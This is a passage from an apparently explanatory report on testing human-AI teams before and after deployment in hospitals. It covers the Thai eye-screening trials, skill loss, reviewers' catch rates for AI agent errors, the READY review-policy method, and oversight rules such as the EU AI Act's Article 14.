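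Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. Before the system arrived, a nurse assessed each eye photograph and then sent it to a specialist, and some nurses assessed the photographs much better than others. They found that conditions at the clinics affected the system's performance, the nurses' work and the patients' experience. Poor lighting spoiled photographs, weak internet connections delayed results, and referrals burdened patients.

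These problems can make each other worse. Between December 2018 and March 2020, Thai researchers and Google tried the eye-screening system on 7,651 patients, and 31.5% of them needed a referral. The reasons included eye disease, poor eyesight and ungradable photographs, so a healthy patient can be referred to a specialist because the room was too dim for a clear photograph. The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease, which shows that even a highly accurate system can lead to many referrals.

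A site visit would probably have revealed the lighting problem in a morning if the visitors had taken photographs with the clinic's own camera and run them through the software. They could have tested the connection too, but a single visit might fall on a good day, so it would have been better to leave a device to measure upload times for a month. The burden of referrals is harder to see, and visitors would have learned about it only if they thought to ask nurses how far away the hospital was and who could afford a day off work. It would have been hard to learn how patients would react to an instant result from a machine without showing them such results.

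NZ Optics reports that Emma Beede recommends evaluating systems in clinics, with clinicians and patients, before wide deployment. The Thai evidence supports this, and most of these problems would have taken little effort to find.

### What changes after the trial

A test can match the ward perfectly on the first day and still mislead, because people's behaviour changes as they use the AI.

#### Learning when to rely on it

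In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) asked 22 endoscopists, most with little experience of AI, to look for early cancer in 96 videos of the gullet, with and without an AI's help. When the endoscopists were wrong at first and the AI was right, they changed to the right answer in only 86 of 240 cases, about as often as the doctors in the data sets without synergy discussed earlier. A short study can't show whether they would have accepted more of the AI's correct advice after six months of using it.

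As Berger and colleagues argued, people need to find out whether they were right in order to improve with practice, and CAD gave radiologists little chance to do so. If a radiologist wrongly dismissed a mark, she might not find out until the cancer was diagnosed a year or more later, by which time she would have dismissed thousands of others. This may be why Lehman and colleagues found no benefit even after the first year. The hospital could help its nurses learn faster by sending them a weekly list of the patients they and the AI had disagreed about, with the outcomes.

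#### Losing skill

People may also get worse at working without the AI. The strongest evidence so far is the 2025 colonoscopy study mentioned earlier, in which endoscopists' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had used AI routinely.

The study was observational. It compared procedures before and after the AI was introduced, and did not randomly assign some endoscopists to work without AI throughout. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists may have been busier. A comparison group that never used AI would help to separate these explanations from any effect of the AI.

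Even if AI exposure caused the fall, the endoscopists may have kept their skill but looked less carefully without the AI because they had grown used to it pointing things out. A reminder might fix that, whereas lost skill would take practice to restore. Roser and colleagues found that when endoscopists watched the videos with AI first and then without it, their confidence fell but their accuracy didn't. That experiment tested only the immediate effect of removing the AI, so it couldn't reveal a gradual loss of skill, and Roser and colleagues note that long-term data are lacking.

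A typical trial is also too small to detect such a loss. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided procedures before introducing the AI and another 820 afterwards, and more if results vary a lot between doctors.

Skill loss can make an AI look better than it is. Suppose endoscopists find adenomas in 28% of patients before they have AI and in 30% with it, but their unaided rate later falls to 22%. A trial then would show a benefit of 8 percentage points, though the detection rate with AI is only 2 points higher than the original unaided rate. The hospital should therefore record its nurses' unaided performance before it introduces the alarm list, for later comparison.

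#### Waiting for a rare error

People watching for something tend to miss it more often when it is rare. If a nurse reviews 20 patients a shift and the AI is wrong about one patient in 200, she will see an error about once every ten shifts. In a mock-up test with six errors among 24 cases, she sees one every few minutes and has good reason to stay alert.

Suppose nurses catch 80% of an AI's errors in the test but only 50% on the ward. If the AI makes one error a day there, we would expect, based on the test, that one gets past the nurses every five days, when in fact one would get past them every two days.

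This effect can cancel out improvements in the AI. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the AI's error rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, but nurses then catch 60% of the errors instead of 80%. The share of patients with an uncaught error stays at 0.2%. Developers should check whether people still notice the AI's mistakes before assuming that a better AI makes the pair safer.

Testing this realistically takes a lot of time. If an error occurs once every ten shifts, the hospital would have to observe 300 shifts to see 30 errors. A quicker approach is to run the same simulation with frequent errors for some nurses and infrequent errors for others, and check whether the second group catches a smaller share of them.

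### From the laboratory to the ward

A hospital can move from the laboratory to full use in steps, each of which makes the test more realistic in some respects:

| Step | What happens | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-fidelity simulation | nurses work a staged shift with real equipment, actors and interruptions | reliance under time pressure, teamwork, recovery from planted errors | the AI's real error rate, effects of real stakes or months of use |
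| Silent trial | the AI runs on live patients but staff don't see its output | accuracy on the ward's own patients, missing data, number of alerts | whether anyone would rely on it appropriately |
| Limited release | one or two wards use it with extra safeguards | workarounds, workload, learning, effects on other staff | very rare harms, results on less willing wards |

**Simulation** is the only one of these steps in which the hospital can safely give nurses dangerous advice. The hospital can stage the case of the patient whose oxygen was not charted while a second alarm sounds and a relative asks questions. Each session covers few patients, so the hospital should choose cases it found risky in its earlier analysis and mock-up tests.

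A silent trial would quickly reveal the problem of uncharted oxygen, because the AI would rank patients on late data just as it would in use. In Thailand, a silent trial using the clinics' own cameras and internet connections could have revealed the bad photographs and the delays. It would not have revealed the burden of referrals, because nobody would have acted on the results.

The test has to run long enough to include some emergencies. If 30 patients deteriorate in three months and the AI flags 24 of them, its detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 92%. The selective labels problem also applies, so some correct flags will look like false alarms.

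If nurses record their own judgements during the silent trial, the hospital can also count how often they and the AI disagree. Even a long trial can't show how well the nurses would settle those disagreements, because they never have to decide whose answer to follow.

A silent trial also misses any effect the AI has on its own data. If nurses start charting oxygen promptly because they know the list depends on it, the AI will become more accurate. If they visit low-ranked patients less often, it will have fewer readings and may become less accurate.

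Limited release tests reliance with real patients, so it needs a safeguard. In the Thai study of 7,651 patients, specialists in the region checked every image that the system had assessed. This protected patients, but such checks can also affect the results, because nurses who know that a specialist will check the AI may take less care or follow it more readily. The hospital therefore has to keep measuring reliance after the specialist checks end.

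The choice of wards matters too, because enthusiastic managers usually volunteer first and their staff may get more training and support than staff on later wards will. The hospital can reduce this problem by listing all the willing wards and drawing lots for the order in which they get the system. The wards still waiting serve as a comparison group, which also helps rule out seasonal or staffing changes like those that could explain the colonoscopy results.

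Even a smooth release gives limited reassurance about rare disasters. By the rule of thumb from the last section, 2,000 patients without a missed emergency show only that the rate is probably below 0.15%, and the bound is higher if the same few nurses made all the decisions. A hospital group with 100,000 such patients a year could still have up to 150 missed emergencies a year, so it has to keep counting them after every ward has the system.

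## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to deploy

After its trial of the alarm list, the hypothetical hospital has scores for the nurses alone, the AI alone, and the nurses with the AI. Its managers still have to decide how large a gain is worthwhile, which failures they won't accept, and how much of the nurses' time the system may take.

### Nurses, AI or both

If the nurses do best alone, the hospital has no reason to install the system. If the pair does best by enough to justify its cost, the hospital should use the pair. The decision is harder when the AI does best alone, which is what happened on average in experiments that measured all three.

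Suppose the hospital makes 10,000 of these decisions a year, and the pair gets 4% wrong and the AI alone 3%. Keeping nurses in the decision then causes 100 extra errors a year and takes their time. It may also be unfair to the nurses, who could be blamed for AI errors they had little chance of catching.

The usual reasons for keeping a person are accountability, unusual cases and contestability, but each calls for a person in a different place:

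- **Accountability** means that somebody answers for the results. That could be a manager who audits the system and can switch it off. A nurse who approves 300 recommendations a shift can't really answer for each of them.
- **Unusual cases** need a person at the moment of decision. This is the best argument for keeping the nurse, but it only works if she notices when a case is unusual. The hospital can test that by planting such cases in a simulation.
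- **Contestability** means that someone affected by a decision can challenge it and get it reversed. This takes a person with the authority and information to reopen the case afterwards. It does little for a patient whom the AI has ranked low, because he won't know there is anything to challenge.

The AI's solo score may also overstate how well it would perform on its own. In the trial, nurses still examined the patients and charted their oxygen, so the "AI alone" depended on their work. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes removing human operators, or greatly reducing their role, as creating new testing problems that call for repeated evaluation. A hospital that wants to take nurses out of the decision should therefore test that arrangement too, rather than rely only on the AI's score from the trial of the pair.

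### Setting the criteria before the trial

The hospital should write down what would count as success before it sees any results. Otherwise, someone who wants the system can usually find a standard that it meets. Here are three criteria for the alarm list, with invented results from a trial of 40 nurses and 400 patients, 60 of whom received wrong advice:

| Criterion | Threshold | Result (95% interval) | Met? |
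|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain over nurses alone | at least 2 points | 5 points (2.1 to 7.9) | yes |
| Change when the AI is wrong | no worse than −10 points | −3 points (−9.6 to 3.6) | yes, barely |
| Extra work for each nurse | at most 20 minutes a shift | 14 minutes (11 to 17) | yes |

To meet a criterion, the whole interval must be on the right side of the threshold. This protects the hospital from a lucky result, but a good design will often fail in a trial of modest size. With the precision assumed here, a system with a true gain of 4 points would fail to meet the 2-point minimum criterion about three times in four. For an 80% chance of passing, the true gain would have to be about 6 points. A design that misses a criterion may therefore still be good, and the hospital may need more data to find out.

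The floor for the worst class of case is the hardest to verify because that class has the fewest patients. If the hospital had set the limit at a loss of 5 points, the result above would not have met the criterion. Even 400 patients with wrong advice would have narrowed the interval only to about −6 to 0. A hospital that wants a stricter floor than it can feasibly test has to improve the design or add a safeguard.

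A floor can block a system that does more good than harm. Suppose the alarm list would prevent 30 missed emergencies a year when it is right and cause 5 when it is wrong. Rejecting it for those 5 would leave patients worse off overall. But the estimate of 5 depends on the AI's error rate, which can change, and a redesign might prevent most of those misses. A sensible compromise is to let a failed floor block full release, but to allow a closely monitored limited release if the weighted total is clearly positive.

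The limit on workload stops a team from improving accuracy in ways that take more time than the ward has. It should cover everyone the system makes work for, including the doctors whom nurses call.

### What a reviewer of an AI agent lets through

Now suppose the hospital also wants an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks in several steps, to book tests and update records. A reviewer approves or stops each action. Of 1,000 actions, 50 are wrong. The reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 3% of the correct ones:

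| | Correct actions | Wrong actions |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | about 922 | 20 |
| Stopped | about 28 | 30 |

Review cuts the share of wrong actions from 5% to about 2%, and nearly half of the actions the reviewer stops were fine. If errors are independent, a reviewer who looks fairly effective on single actions would still let at least one wrong action through in 33% of 20-step tasks, compared with 64% without review.

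Whether this is worthwhile depends on how serious the errors are. Suppose a check takes one minute, stopping a correct action wastes 10 minutes, and catching a wrong one saves two hours of repairs. The reviewer then saves 3,600 minutes and uses about 1,285. If the agent improves until only 10 actions in 1,000 are wrong, the same reviewer saves 720 minutes and uses about 1,297. Review takes more time than it saves when the agent's error rate is below about 1.8%. At that point, the hospital should limit review to actions that could do serious damage or that the agent is likely to get wrong.

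The 60% catch rate is very uncertain if the test was small. If the reviewer caught 30 of 50 planted errors, the 95% interval for her catch rate is about 45% to 74%, so she could miss between 13 and 27 errors per 1,000 actions.

### READY

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Scale AI, propose a method for deciding which of an agent's results a person should review. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. An organisation chooses a target for the share of final results that are correct, and the method looks for the cheapest review policy that meets it.

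In the version they tested, the agent finishes its work and states how confident it is. Results above a confidence threshold go through without review, and a person reviews the rest. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases that go through without review, a is the agent's accuracy on those cases, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. An organisation can measure h by having people review the cases, or it can assume a value.

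The team picks the threshold on one set of cases, freezes it, and then uses a second set to check whether the 95% lower bound on R reaches the target. A threshold that only just meets the target on the first set may fail the second check, because part of its success on the first set is luck. Chatrath and colleagues therefore aimed 5 points above the target. Across the targets they tried, 95% of policies passed the second check, compared with 46% without the margin.

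The output is a "deployment profile" that lists the review policy, whether it qualified, its reliability and lower bound, the share of cases that people must review, the operating cost, any special risks of the work, and the assumptions behind these findings.

#### Sixteen agents and no reviewers

Chatrath and colleagues tested the method with 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, from a benchmark that several of them had helped to create. For example, one question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. They used half the questions to set the thresholds and half to check them, with a target of 76%. Fifteen of the 16 systems qualified. These four show how much the review burden varied:

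| System | Accuracy alone (first half) | Cases for review | Reliability with review | Lower bound | Lowest h that qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | none |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence was a poorer guide to whether it was right. GLM-5.2 sent so few cases for review that even a perfect reviewer could not have made it qualify. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence values and qualified only at a threshold that sent every case to a person, so it did no work unsupervised.

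The comparison is rough at any single target. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate alone, and Qwen-3.7-Plus's confidence was the better guide, but it needed far more review because the nearest threshold it could use overshot the target.

The weakest input is h, the reviewers' success rate. No clinician reviewed any of these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% right, and they say that every result depends on this assumption. The true rate may be lower, because the cases that reach a reviewer are harder than average and she may see the agent's wrong answer before she forms her own. If the agent is wrong in half the cases seen by the reviewer from the last example, and she corrects every error she catches, her success rate is 0.5 × 97% + 0.5 × 60%, or 78.5%. If that were the rate for every system, six of the 15 would no longer qualify, including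 GPT-5.4.

The assumption also determines how the partly automated policies compare with full human review. If clinicians really got 90% right, having them review everything would give better results than any of those policies. The agents would save labour but reduce accuracy, and 76% is a low standard for a clinical audit. READY is a good way to organise the evidence, and the column for the lowest acceptable h gives a hospital a definite number to check. But until someone measures h with real reviewers, the profile describes joint performance that nobody has observed.

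### What official rules demand

Official rules differ in whether they ask for this kind of measurement at all.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum number of errors that overseers must catch, or require a test of whether the person and AI together do better than either alone.

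These duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed their original start dates of August 2026 and August 2027. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, which AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* describes as systems that fall under sectoral legislation.

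The US FDA's 2016 **human factors guidance for medical devices** recommends testing the finished device with representative users in realistic simulated conditions, typically with at least 15 people from each distinct user group. The testers watch for errors on critical tasks, where a mistake could cause serious harm. Such a test would reveal that nurses misread the risk label. It is less suited to detecting when a nurse correctly reads a wrong label and believes it, because the guidance defines a use error as an act that differs from what the manufacturer expected. Separate FDA guidance on software that helps doctors find abnormalities on scans describes studies that do measure joint performance, by comparing readers with and without the software.

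**The US Defense Department** has both guidance and binding policy. In May 2024, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2024) announced a set of advisory testing frameworks, one of them on human-systems integration, the fit between a system and the people who use it. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that testing this fit, and how well people's trust matches what the system can do, is critical to avoiding costly rework. The binding policy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which also sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled systems. US law defines an operational test as a field test, under realistic combat conditions, of whether typical military users can use the system effectively. The result therefore reflects people and system together, although no single pass mark applies to every system.

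**Nuclear power** comes closest to what earlier sections recommended. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review guidance, NUREG-0711, calls for "integrated system validation" of a new control room. Licensed operators who did not help design the control room run a simulated plant through normal operation, equipment failures and accidents. The applicant states in advance which measures decide whether the design passes, and also records others, such as workload and awareness of the plant's state, to help explain the result.

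| Rule or guidance | Person able to intervene | Test with real users | Measured joint performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | required | not specified | not required |
| FDA human-factors guidance | not its subject | recommended | errors in use only |
| US defence operational testing | depends on the system | required | yes, as mission results |
| Nuclear control-room validation | assumed | expected | yes, with pass marks |

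Even the stricter tests use small samples. If 15 nurses use a device and none makes a particular error, up to 18% of all nurses might still make it. If six control-room crews each handle a simulated accident correctly, the true failure rate could be as high as 39%. Both figures are 95% upper bounds. None of the four routinely tests whether the person and AI together do better than the AI alone, either.

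### Do oversight mandates protect anyone?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that they wrongly assume people can catch an algorithm's errors, when the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. Such policies create "a false sense of security", in which agencies adopt doubtful algorithms because a person is nominally in charge, and both agency and vendor can avoid responsibility when something goes wrong. Working conditions make this worse, because overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule, as Green notes in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

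Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show empirical evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The justification would then need democratic review and approval before the agency could go ahead.

One reply is that people sometimes contribute something the algorithm lacks. In the Wisconsin bail trial, judges were clearly more accurate than the risk score about new violent crime. But this doesn't justify the mandates, because showing judges the score did not significantly improve their decisions. Learning either fact required a trial, which supports Green's demand for evidence.

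A second reply is that testing can be expensive. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether an organisation meets Article 14. An auditor could use a checklist that asks, for example, whether the overseer has been trained and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers could have overseers monitor the system for a set time and count how many bad outputs they catch. The checklist is cheap, but an organisation might pass it with oversight that doesn't work. The experiment needs specialists, its results may not carry over to another workplace, and it might need repeating after each change of software or staff. Small businesses could struggle to afford it.

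Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist gives an unclear result. But a checklist can also give a clear result that is wrong. A nurse may have completed her training on over-reliance, know where the stop button is, and still accept the system's low-risk label when it is wrong. It would be better to choose the method by the stakes, using experiments for systems whose errors could kill or imprison someone and checklists for the rest.

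Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14's duty to keep people aware of over-reliance is difficult to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. For example, the alarm list's supplier can warn nurses about over-reliance, but the hospital decides how many patients each nurse looks after.

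The first stage of Green's proposal is the strongest. A hospital could adopt it immediately by not counting a nurse's check of the output as a safeguard until it has measured how often nurses catch errors. The second stage suits government agencies better than hospitals. A public body that reviews such evidence would need help to tell a good trial from a poor one.

### When to test again

Approval applies to the human-AI pair that the hospital tested, and a software update can change that pair even when it makes the AI more accurate. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, showed this with an online game in which players decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting right advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Players could also buy a guaranteed correct answer, but then they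 earned nothing for that object. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting all its advice earned nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn which objects it got wrong, such as blue squares.

Halfway through the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some players, the update only removed errors, so that Marvin failed only on small blue squares instead of all blue squares, and these players earned more than before. For others, it introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right. They did worse than players who had received no update, because what they had learned about Marvin was now misleading.

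Players' results settled again as they learned the new pattern. But they found out after every object whether they had been right, and nurses rarely do, so recovery on a ward could take much longer. The game was also designed so that players had no expertise of their own to use, whereas a nurse who can judge patients for herself has some protection.

Bansal and colleagues propose a compatibility score for updates:

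compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

A score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors. The hospital can calculate it from stored cases before any nurse sees the new version. An overall score can still hide the problem. Suppose an update to the hospital's agent cuts wrong actions from 50 to 30 per 1,000, but 25 of the 30 are of a new kind. The compatibility score is 925/950, or 97%. If the reviewer catches 60% of the old kind and only 20% of the new, she misses 2 of the old kind and 20 of the new. Those 22 missed errors exceed the 20 she missed before the update, even though the agent now makes 40% fewer mistakes. The hospital should therefore check what the new errors have in common, and especially whether they fall on cases where staff have learned to trust the agent.

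Developers can also train an update to be compatible with the old version by penalising errors the old version did not make. Bansal and colleagues tested this on predicting reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults. They found that some compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, but that high compatibility could reduce it a lot. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) eased this trade-off by fitting updates to individual users, with improvements of around 20% on average and up to 300% for some users. But on a ward, this would mean that nurses who share patients work with different versions of the AI.

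Under READY's requalification rules, a team recalculates the profile from existing records if only the assumptions change, such as the target or the cost of review. If the agent, its tools or the kind of cases changes, the team has to run the agent again. But a team that assumes the reviewer's success rate, rather than measuring it, can rerun the updated agent and still use the old value of h. The Marvin experiment is evidence against doing this. Teams should also remeasure how well reviewers check the AI whenever it is updated.

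For the alarm list, the hospital could set its triggers when it approves the system:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New version of the AI | run it on stored cases, then test nurses on the new kinds of error |
| New screen, or a different order of advice and judgement | a trial with nurses |
| Different patients, such as a children's ward | a silent trial, then a trial with nurses |
| Fewer staff, or many new ones | workload and catch rate |
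| A marked rise or fall in how often nurses override the AI | a review of recent disagreements, then planted errors in a simulation |

The last trigger is ambiguous, because an override rate can fall when the AI improves as well as when nurses stop checking. The hospital can tell the two apart by planting errors and measuring the share that nurses catch. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that share from 60% to 40%, it would need about 100 errors before the update and 100 after. If it relied on the agent's own errors, which occur in 30 of every 1,000 actions, it would need more than 3,000 reviewed actions after each update. A supplier that releases updates every month could replace a version before the hospital had finished checking it, so the purchase contract should let the hospital refuse or delay an update.
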